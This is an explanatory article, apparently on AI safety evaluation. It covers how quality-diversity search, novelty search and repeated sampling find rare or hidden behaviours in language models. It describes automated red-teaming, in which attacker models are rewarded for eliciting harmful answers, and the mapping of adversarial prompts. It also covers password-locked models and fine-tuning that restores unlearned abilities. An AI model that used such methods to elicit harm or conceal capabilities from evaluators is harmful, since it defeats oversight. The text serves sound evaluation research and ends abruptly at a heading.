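# Quality-diversity search for finding hidden behaviours in language models

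## What sampling-based evaluation sees and what it can miss

Developers test a language model mostly by sampling. They give it prompts, collect its answers and count how many show a fault. The training that makes a model helpful and safe also makes its answers more alike, so a behaviour may remain in the model but hardly ever appear in the sample. The question is whether this narrowing hides behaviours from evaluators, and whether novelty search and quality-diversity search recover them better than sampling with more randomness. Novelty search rewards results that differ from earlier ones, while quality-diversity search builds a collection of results that are each good and differ from one another.

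### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after that. The loop runs until the program picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, picture the process as a walk down a branching tree. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along its path:

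P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for every possible answer to one prompt. It is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish with a probability close to zero. An evaluator sees only a few answers drawn from it. The opening of an answer matters a great deal because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.999, all the answers that open in any other way have a combined probability of 0.001.

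Two settings change the odds before the program picks a token. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, then drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The example below shows how the settings work for an invented vocabulary of three tokens.

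| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (unchanged) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| T = 2 | 0.703 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |

Token C's probability rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13 at the high temperature, and falls to about 1 in 8,000 at the low one. Under top-p its probability is zero, so no number of samples will produce it. An evaluator who leaves top-p on while looking for rare behaviour may therefore have ruled some of it out before starting. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so A remains the most likely at every setting.

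Entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how uncertain a draw is. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it gives an effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely options that would make a draw just as uncertain. For the three tokens above, that number is about 1.4 at temperature 1 and about 2.2 at temperature 2. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single token choice, but they also construct a toy model in which it lowers the entropy of the whole answer.

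### What happens to a model after pretraining

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and continues almost any text in almost any style. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves.

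Post-training usually has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate well-made example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that *WildTrace* (2026) describes, takes a question with a preferred and a rejected answer and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, which may be answers that people like or, as with mathematics and code, answers that pass a program's check. One widely used version samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score well relative to the rest of the group more likely.

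All of this moves probability from some answers to others. Yang and colleagues found that such training can cut the effective number of choices at the start of an answer from 12 in a base model to 1.2. Researchers call this loss of variety diversity collapse or mode collapse.

### How an evaluation arrives at a rate

An evaluator chooses a set of prompts, draws one or more answers to each, and passes every answer to a judge, which decides whether it shows the behaviour. The result is the rate at which the behaviour appears. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this process. Given a description of a behaviour, it generates scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, runs them on the model under test and scores the transcripts. The elicitation rate is the share of runs that score above a threshold.

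In red-teaming, where testers deliberately look for inputs or outputs that show failures, the usual measure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this name is slightly misleading, because the rate is normally the share of harmful requests on which the tester succeeded, however many tries that took. If a request has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe answer on each draw, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 392 draws is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The same model can therefore score 1% or 98% on the same request, depending on whether the score is for one draw or 392. The paper shows that published comparisons have mixed these two kinds of score.

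Then there is the judge. It may be a person, a simple search for keywords or, very often, another language model, and it makes mistakes in both directions:

measured rate = (share of true cases caught) × (true rate) + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − true rate)

A decent judge is good enough for common behaviours, but false alarms dominate the measured rate for rare ones. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one answer in 1,000 and the judge catches every case, but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven flagged answers are mistakes. Automated search makes this worse because it tends to move towards answers that the judge wrongly flags. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report in *WeirdChat*, a public catalogue of odd model behaviours, that their first judge for self-harm advice flagged a suggestion to apply ice to the skin.

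Even a perfect judge can miss a rare behaviour, because it sees only the answers that were sampled. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. If that probability is p, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, the chance is about 10% with 100 samples, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. An evaluator who finds no failures in 1,000 answers can say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in public use process billions of queries a day. A failure rate of 0.3% over one billion queries would mean three million failures.

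The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs once deployed. Its causes include rare behaviour, outdated or leaked test questions, and models' growing ability to tell a test from real use.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators use sampling to measure both capabilities and propensities. A capability is something a model can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a propensity as a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, such as flattery, bias or caution. More capability does not make a model worse at a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is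 worth the most on average ($15). A very timid model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both do worse than they could, even if they are good at arithmetic.

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another (Nordby, 2025, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*). Capability elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it, therefore involves trying as many prompts and methods as is practical. A propensity is measured by how often the behaviour occurs, so a single instance found after 10,000 attempts is almost no evidence of a tendency. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity by examining what models would do if they had dangerous tools, rather than what they can do.

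Many safety tests don't separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that refuses a harmful request may lack the knowledge to comply, or may have the knowledge and a strong tendency to refuse, and the refusal looks the same in both cases. If a search eventually finds a harmful answer, the model has the knowledge. Finding out how often ordinary users would get such an answer requires a separate measurement on ordinary prompts.

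### Three senses of "hidden"

A hidden behaviour is something a model can do that a given evaluation does not show. This definition covers three different situations, which a harmless example can separate. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chat model ever answers an English question in Russian. The evaluator asks one question in English and samples 20 answers, all of which are in English.

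The model may answer this very question in Russian once in 5,000 times. The behaviour is then rare under the tested prompt, and the way to find it is to search over outputs, either by drawing far more answers to the same question or by sampling in a way that favours unusual ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model gave one answer per request, built from the likeliest token at each step, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise could come from errors by the judge that classified the answers, because a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% for another model, Olmo-3-7B,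 so false alarms are probably not the main explanation, although a judge can err more often on one model than on another.

A behaviour can also be common under a prompt nobody tested. The tested question might almost never get a Russian answer, while a differently worded or formatted version gets one nine times in ten. Sampling a million more answers to the original question would waste money, so the evaluator has to search over prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, laid out under "scenario" and "task" tags. Across the behaviours in their catalogue, the prompts that worked produced the behaviour in anywhere from 1% to nearly all of the answers.

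The remaining possibility is that the developer has trained the model so firmly to write English that no prompt anyone can think of makes it write Russian, yet a few steps of further training on Russian text make it fluent, far sooner than a model that never learned the language. Because changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can recover the behaviour when prompting can't, the evaluator has to search over weights. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe two precedents. Researchers have built password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret password, and a small amount of fine-tuning unlocked the ability without the password. Other researchers applied "unlearning" methods meant to erase an ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning brought it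 back.

The three cases differ in how the elicitation probability p(x, θ) depends on the prompt x and the weights θ. Let x₀ be the prompt that the evaluator tested. When the behaviour is rare, p(x₀, θ) is small but above zero. When the behaviour needs an untested prompt, p(x₀, θ) is close to zero, but p(x, θ) is large for some other x. When the behaviour needs new weights, p(x, θ) is close to zero for every prompt the evaluator can find, but p(x, θ′) is large for some weights θ′ near θ.

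"Every prompt the evaluator can find" is a practical limit that depends on the evaluator. Anyone with the password to a password-locked model can see its hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues use fine-tuning mostly on behaviours that some prompt does trigger, but one that an auditor would be unlikely to guess. Unlike the other searches, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may teach the model a new behaviour rather than recover a hidden one. Judging whether a behaviour is "a short distance" away therefore requires a comparison, for instance with how long a similar model that lacks the behaviour takes to learn it.

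### Three views on where to look

Some researchers think evaluators should deliberately search for diversity, because prompt search that pursues only the highest score often collapses onto a small family of successful prompts (Shelar and Desell, 2026, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*). Others, including Jones and colleagues, would draw more samples, estimate each prompt's elicitation probability and extrapolate from the highest values to the scale of public use. A third group trains either an investigator model to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour or, as Kane and colleagues do, the tested model itself.

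## The case for searching for diversity on purpose

Some researchers argue that a search should treat finding behaviours that differ from those already found as a goal in its own right. Post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, and once a model has settled on one way of answering, drawing more samples mostly produces repeats. An automated search for prompts can narrow in the same way if it optimises only for a harm score. An evaluator who has to fix a model, or decide whether to release it, needs to know what kinds of failure it has and where they occur.

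### Repeated answers and repeated attacks

The cost of repeats is easy to work out. Suppose a model has 11 kinds of answer to a prompt, and let π_i be the probability of kind i. The expected number of kinds that appear in n independent samples is

Σ_i [1 − (1 − π_i)^n]

If all 11 kinds are equally likely, 100 samples will almost certainly include every one. If training has pushed one kind up to 99% and left the other ten at 0.1% each, 100 samples include about two kinds on average, and 1,000 samples include about seven. The missing kinds do turn up eventually, so the problem is how many samples it takes to find them. Independent sampling doesn't use earlier results, so the thousandth draw is as likely to give the common answer as the first.

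Evaluators can also train a second language model to write attack prompts. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the variety of attacks changes when only success is rewarded. The attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, received a reward of 1 when a judge classed the target's answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The target, a smaller Phi model, meanwhile learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava turned every attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates to the attacker, that average had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value in all three runs. Over the same period, the typical success rate of the attacks in training rose from 4% to 40%.

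The loss of variety came late. In two runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and in every run it took at least ten updates to fall below three quarters of its starting value. Tava chose when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable than they appear. The experiment also had no comparison group with a different reward, so it doesn't establish how much of the loss a reward for variety would have prevented.

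*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) offers some evidence on the effects of rewarding diversity. The researchers gave the attacker an extra reward for differing from a set of reference attacks. Its success rate fell slightly on the kind of request it had trained on but rose on other kinds, and its successful attacks were more varied. With some settings, the extra reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

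In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, whose finding Tava set out to reproduce, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tried to restore variety by keeping the attacker's choice of tokens uncertain. One method held the entropy of the token choices steady, but the dominant attack strategy stayed the same. Another added a bonus for entropy, which helped slightly but was hard to tune. They concluded that real diversity probably needs "a signal defined in strategy rather than token space". A model can vary its words a great deal and still use the same strategy every time. Their tests concerned training bonuses, so they don't show what a higher sampling temperature would do, but temperature also acts on tokens.

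### Why an evaluator would want a map

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which applies quality-diversity search to prompts, gives two reasons for seeking variety directly. First, a prompt that brings out one kind of harm may need only small changes to bring out another, so each success is a starting point for finding more. Second, a narrow diagnosis leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and a developer who wants to train a model to resist attacks needs varied examples.

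*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes such a map of the weaknesses of a program that plays simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and looked in each cell for the situation in which the program fell furthest short of a reference player. The map shows a developer in which parts of the pitch the program plays badly, whereas a search for the single worst situation would have returned only one point.

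Spreading search effort evenly over a map is a choice about values as well as method. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) say in *Quality Diversity* that the approach treats all parts of the space as equally important and puts diversity ahead of quality. That suits an evaluator who wants to know the range of a model's failures, but it is less suited to one who fears a particular catastrophic failure and would rather find it than nine mild ones.

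### Novelty search

The methods come from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies some of them with small random changes, called mutations, and selects which ones to copy next. Normally it selects by fitness, a score for how close a candidate is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such a score can lead a search away from its goal. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart, even though pulling looks like progress. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the solution in a reasonable time. The intermediate results that do lead there are called stepping stones, and they may score poorly.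 In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious a goal is, the less guidance its score gives.

Novelty search drops the fitness score. To reward difference instead, it needs a description of each candidate's behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1..k} dist(x, μ_i)

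Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. With k = 3, a candidate whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, and one whose nearest neighbours are 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. Candidates that score above a set threshold enter the archive, which stops the search from drifting back to behaviours it has already found. The program still checks every candidate against the goal, but uses the result only to decide when to stop.

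Lehman and Stanley describe a two-legged robot learning to walk. At first it always falls over, and novelty search rewards each new way of falling. Once the search has found the easy ways to fall, a robot can only do something new by staying upright for a while. Rewarding distance covered might instead favour the robot that falls the farthest forward, which doesn't lead to walking.

Lehman and Stanley's main experiment used a simulated robot in two mazes. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, four showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned these readings into movement. Both mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. Only networks whose ancestors had finished much farther from the goal than a robot in a dead end would could solve the hard maze. Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three kinds of reward, 40 times each,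 for up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The goal-seeking version rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, the novelty version rewarded them for finishing where no earlier robot had, and the third version gave them random scores.

| Reward | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty of the final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
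| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and goal-seeking both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and goal-seeking about 56,000. How far these results apply to language models depends on whether their failures are deceptive in the same sense. If prompts that come a little closer to a failure usually lead to it, searching with a plain harm score will find that failure, and the maze results give no reason to abandon the score.

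In further runs, novelty search's performance depended heavily on how behaviour was described. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a grid of only 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, novelty search still solved it, but took about three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Places on opposite sides of the maze can be the same distance from the goal, so a useful stepping stone can get the same description as a dead end.

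They also removed two of the outer walls, so robots could wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking in 2 of 100, which was not a significant difference. The space of possible texts is much more like this open maze than the walled one. A language model can produce new nonsense indefinitely, so an evaluator who rewards novelty alone risks collecting many odd but harmless answers.

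### Competing only with neighbours

Quality-diversity search reintroduces a measure of quality without letting the best kind of solution crowd out the rest. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) used an early version, novelty search with local competition, to evolve virtual animals in a physics simulation. It measured each animal's fitness by the distance it travelled and described its body by height, mass and number of moving joints.

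Rewarding novelty alone produced many different bodies, but none could move effectively. Adding an ordinary fitness reward again made every animal compete with every other, so a light, tall body had to match the speed of a medium one that was better suited to running. Local competition scores an animal by how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape it outruns. A slow, tall animal that outruns 12 of its neighbours therefore scores higher than a much faster animal that outruns only 5 of its own. The search rewards both novelty and this local score.

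Lehman and Stanley compared four versions over 15 runs each: fitness alone, novelty alone, novelty with global competition, and novelty with local competition. Global competition found the fastest animals, but most of its runs settled on one body plan. Local competition made the best use of the different body types on average, and a typical run ended with worm-like animals, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers in the same population. The fastest animals from local competition were slower than those from global competition, because a population of 1,000 spread over many body types has fewer members available for improving the fastest. An evaluator faces the same trade-off between finding the most serious failure overall and finding a serious failure of each kind.

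### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a simpler algorithm that stores its results in a fixed grid. The user chooses the features that form the grid's axes, called descriptors, and divides each into intervals or categories. Each cell keeps only the best solution found for it so far, called its elite. The algorithm works as follows.

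1. Initialise: generate some random solutions, measure their fitness and descriptors, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Select: pick a filled cell at random.
3. Mutate: make a changed copy of the solution in that cell.
4. Evaluate: measure the copy's fitness and descriptors.
5. Place: find the cell in which the copy belongs, which need not be its parent's.
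6. Replace: store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the current occupant. Otherwise drop it.
7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

MAP-Elites only compares solutions within the same cell, so a weak solution survives as long as it is the best in its cell. It looks up just one cell for each new solution, whereas novelty search has to compute the solution's distances to its neighbours.

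As an example with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator wants prompts that make a chat model agree with a false claim. The grid has three topics (arithmetic, history and cooking) and three ways for the user to present the claim (plainly, as an expert, or while upset). Fitness is the share of answers in which the model agrees, and each mutation changes the topic, the presentation or the wording. The two random starting prompts are a plain arithmetic claim, which scores 0.05, and a plain history claim, which scores 0.30.

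| Step | Selected prompt | Cell of the mutated copy | Copy's fitness | Result | Filled cells | Sum of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | arithmetic/plain and history/plain | 0.05 and 0.30 | both enter the grid | 2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | history/plain (0.30) | history/expert | 0.20 | fills an empty cell | 3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | history/expert (0.20) | cooking/expert | 0.70 | fills an empty cell | 4 | 1.25 |
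| 3 | arithmetic/plain (0.05) | arithmetic/plain | 0.15 | replaces 0.05 | 4 | 1.35 |
| 4 | cooking/expert (0.70) | history/expert | 0.55 | replaces 0.20 | 4 | 1.70 |
| 5 | history/expert (0.55) | history/plain | 0.10 | the search drops it, and 0.30 stays | 4 | 1.70 |

The grid now looks like this:

| | Plain | Expert | Upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.15 | empty | empty |
| History | 0.30 | 0.55 | empty |
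| Cooking | empty | 0.70 | empty |

The history prompt from step 1 is the stepping stone. It scored 0.20, below its parent's 0.30, so a search that kept only its best prompt would have discarded it. One more change turned it into the strongest prompt in the grid, which scored 0.70. The other way to reach that prompt by changing one thing at a time goes through a plain cooking claim. Suppose that claim would have scored 0.10. Both routes then pass through a prompt weaker than the parent, and a search that accepts only improvements can't follow either. At step 4 the cooking prompt produced a much better history prompt, so progress in one cell helped another.

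### Measuring what a search has found

Coverage, one of two numbers that summarise an archive, is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 4 of 9, or 44%. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that a solution could fill, because some combinations may be impossible, but an evaluator rarely knows which ones. An empty cell can mean that no such failure exists or that the search failed to find it.

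The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, adds up the best fitness in every cell:

QD-score = Σ_{i=1..t} Q_i

Here t is the number of cells and Q_i is the highest fitness in cell i, or zero if the cell is empty. In the example, the sum is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.70. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) states the same aim for a behaviour space B with no grid: find a solution θ_b for every point b in B so as to maximise ∫_B f(θ_b) db, where f is the fitness.

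Coverage and QD-score can each mislead on their own. Nine weak prompts that each score 0.19 would give full coverage and a QD-score of 1.71, almost the same QD-score as the four prompts above. Pugh and colleagues ran a maze experiment with 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs that used the direction the robot faced as a descriptor scored above 950,000, but three filled every cell and scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. They scored lower because many of their cells held robots that had never left the first trap. QD-scores are comparable only between searches that use the same grid and fitness measure.

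Mouret and Clune's experiment is relevant to language models because it compared MAP-Elites with three other methods, including random sampling. The methods searched for small neural networks that could tell whether a simple pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Each method had the same number of evaluations and 20 runs. MAP-Elites did best on all four measures: coverage, the best single network, and average quality over both the whole grid and the cells it filled. Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of both novelty search with local competition and an ordinary goal-seeking algorithm.

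Mouret and Clune suggest that random sampling did worse because most random networks belong in the middle of the grid. A sample from a corner is then very unlikely, but a search that keeps and mutates its outermost finds can get there gradually. Sampling is a stronger baseline for language models than it was in this test, because a trained model usually produces coherent text, whereas a random neural network usually does nothing useful. A post-trained model's answers cluster even more tightly than random networks do, though, which may favour search. Mouret and Clune also described their data as preliminary and planned to repeat the experiments.

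Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of the elites to see whether the search had used stepping stones. Most elites had parents in nearby cells, and none of those they checked had a parent more than halfway across the grid. But over many generations, the lineages of four randomly chosen elites passed through many regions. They also cite a separate experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

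The method has since spread beyond robots and small networks. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computing laboratory Loria, reports that Meta used MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3 and that Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for new mathematical results.

### What the methods need

All of this depends on descriptors that separate the behaviours an evaluator cares about. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) notes that researchers mostly choose them by hand for each task. The choice affects what the search can find as well as how it sorts the results. Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptors in harder mazes, one recording where a robot finished and the other which way it mostly faced during each fifth of its run. A search for new finishing points eventually reaches the goal, but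 a robot can face every possible sequence of directions without reaching it. In the hardest maze, only one of the direction-only methods reached the goal, twice in 20 runs, and all the direction-only methods did worse than plain goal-seeking. Methods guided by the finishing point did better than goal-seeking. A method that used both descriptors had the highest or joint-highest QD-score in all three mazes.

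Changing a prompt's topic may be like changing the direction a robot faces. Moving from history to cooking makes the prompt different, but not necessarily closer to a failure. Two cells with different labels may even contain the same underlying fault. Pugh and colleagues suggest trying an ordinary goal-seeking search first. If it succeeds repeatedly, the problem is probably easy enough for a single descriptor.

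The fitness measure has to take little compute, because the search uses it at every step. A simulated maze allows hundreds of thousands of evaluations. With a language model, each evaluation requires at least one answer and a verdict from a judge. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 steps to fill a grid of 100 cells.

The measure must also be reliable. MAP-Elites keeps the highest score it has ever recorded in a cell, so it favours lucky measurements. Suppose a prompt brings out a behaviour in 20% of answers, and the evaluator scores it on ten answers. About 3% of the time, at least five of the ten will show the behaviour. If the search tries 100 such prompts in one cell, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will reach that score, and the archive will then list a rate of at least 50% when the true rate is 20%. Evaluators can correct this by scoring the final elites again on fresh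 answers. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is a harder problem, because it will repeat the mistake on the fresh answers.

Finally, mutations have to reach new regions and still produce something that works. Randomly changing a prompt's letters mostly produces gibberish, so recent systems use a language model to rewrite the prompt. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *DÉJÀQ* to build an archive of mathematics problems for training a model, and found that it needed safeguards. A faulty rewrite can become the parent of further faulty ones, so they select heavily rewritten problems less often and regularly refill some cells with clean originals. They also reject rewrites that are too similar to their parents, since a light paraphrase adds nothing to the archive.

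A language model that can rewrite prompts also weakens one of the original reasons for MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune say the algorithm is unnecessary when a search can move directly from one cell to another, because the user could then go through the grid cell by cell. Robot designers can't do that, since nobody knows in advance which blueprint will produce a robot of a given height and speed. An evaluator can ask a language model for a prompt on a given topic in a given style, and Samvelyan and colleagues choose the target cell before each mutation. The archive still provides earlier prompts to build on, and Samvelyan and colleagues found that a version that ignored those prompts had a lower attack success rate.

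## The case for drawing more samples and extrapolating

A map of a model's failures doesn't show how often anyone would run into them, so other researchers start from the model's output distribution. Any rare behaviour has some probability on a given prompt, which an evaluator can measure or, if it is too small, extrapolate from larger ones. A search program picks prompts because they score well, so its mix of prompts differs from the one users send. Jones and colleagues object that optimising for rare behaviours can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. A rate measured on a fair sample of real prompts avoids the first problem. It also comes with a margin of error, unlike an empty archive cell.

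### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

If a behaviour has probability p, N independent answers are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives the formula for seeing it at least once:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. More than a third of evaluators would therefore see none, even though the average number of cases is one. For a chance c of seeing at least one case, an evaluator needs N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) samples.

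| Probability per answer | Chance of a case in 1,000 answers | Chance in 10,000 answers | Answers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | about 3 million |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when an evaluator sees no failures in N answers. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N, since a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower or zero.

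The bound limits a different failure rate depending on how the evaluator chose the prompts. If all N answers are to one prompt, it applies to the failure rate on that prompt. If each answer is to a different prompt drawn at random from real use, it applies to the average failure rate over that use. In that case, one prompt in 10,000 could fail every time, and a test of 1,000 prompts would still show no failures about nine times in ten.

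### What repeated sampling finds

Many safety tests draw one answer per prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much that matters by giving 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had answers with different labels.

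For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared small samples with the most common label among all 20 answers. A single answer matched that label about 92.5% of the time, the majority of three answers 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of small samples, because Larsen drew the samples from the same 20 answers that determined the label. The most common label is also a poor standard for rare behaviour. If a request gets one harmful answer in 20, its most common label is "refusal", so a small sample containing only refusals counts as correct.

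In Larsen's tests, between 5% and 12% of requests received different labels across the five runs even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token and should give the same answer every time. Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked, and the answers diverge from there. Llama gave five identical answers to 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The judge also labelled identical answers inconsistently, which accounted for at least nine of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5.

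Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed a method engineers use to test parts by running them until they fail. In a first test of one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, about 5.5% of answers failed at temperature zero. Broadwater then gave four models the same 90 or so prompts, first sampling three answers per prompt, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100. With 100 answers, every model had fewer prompts without failures, and models that had scored similarly with three answers had clearly different failure rates.

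The size of those differences depended on what counted as a failure. Gemma produced harmful answers 4.3 times as often as another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11.4 when Broadwater also counted answers that failed to refuse, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted too. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries a service handles therefore gives a total that also depends on the definition of failure. Broadwater also warns that answers from a live service may not be fully independent, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

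Broadwater's estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough to measure failures that occur in several answers out of 100, but 50 clean answers to a prompt rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Larsen's advice to use three or ten samples has the same limitation.

Both studies used mostly small models, and the best current ones are far more reliable. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found a similar gap in 18 recent models. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The paper compares pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, with pass^k, the chance that all k are. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

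The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a correct answer on every repeat and every variant, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family of variants at least once in four tries, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so every time. The questions test correctness rather than safety. The researchers kept only questions that any of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

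### From a few tries to many

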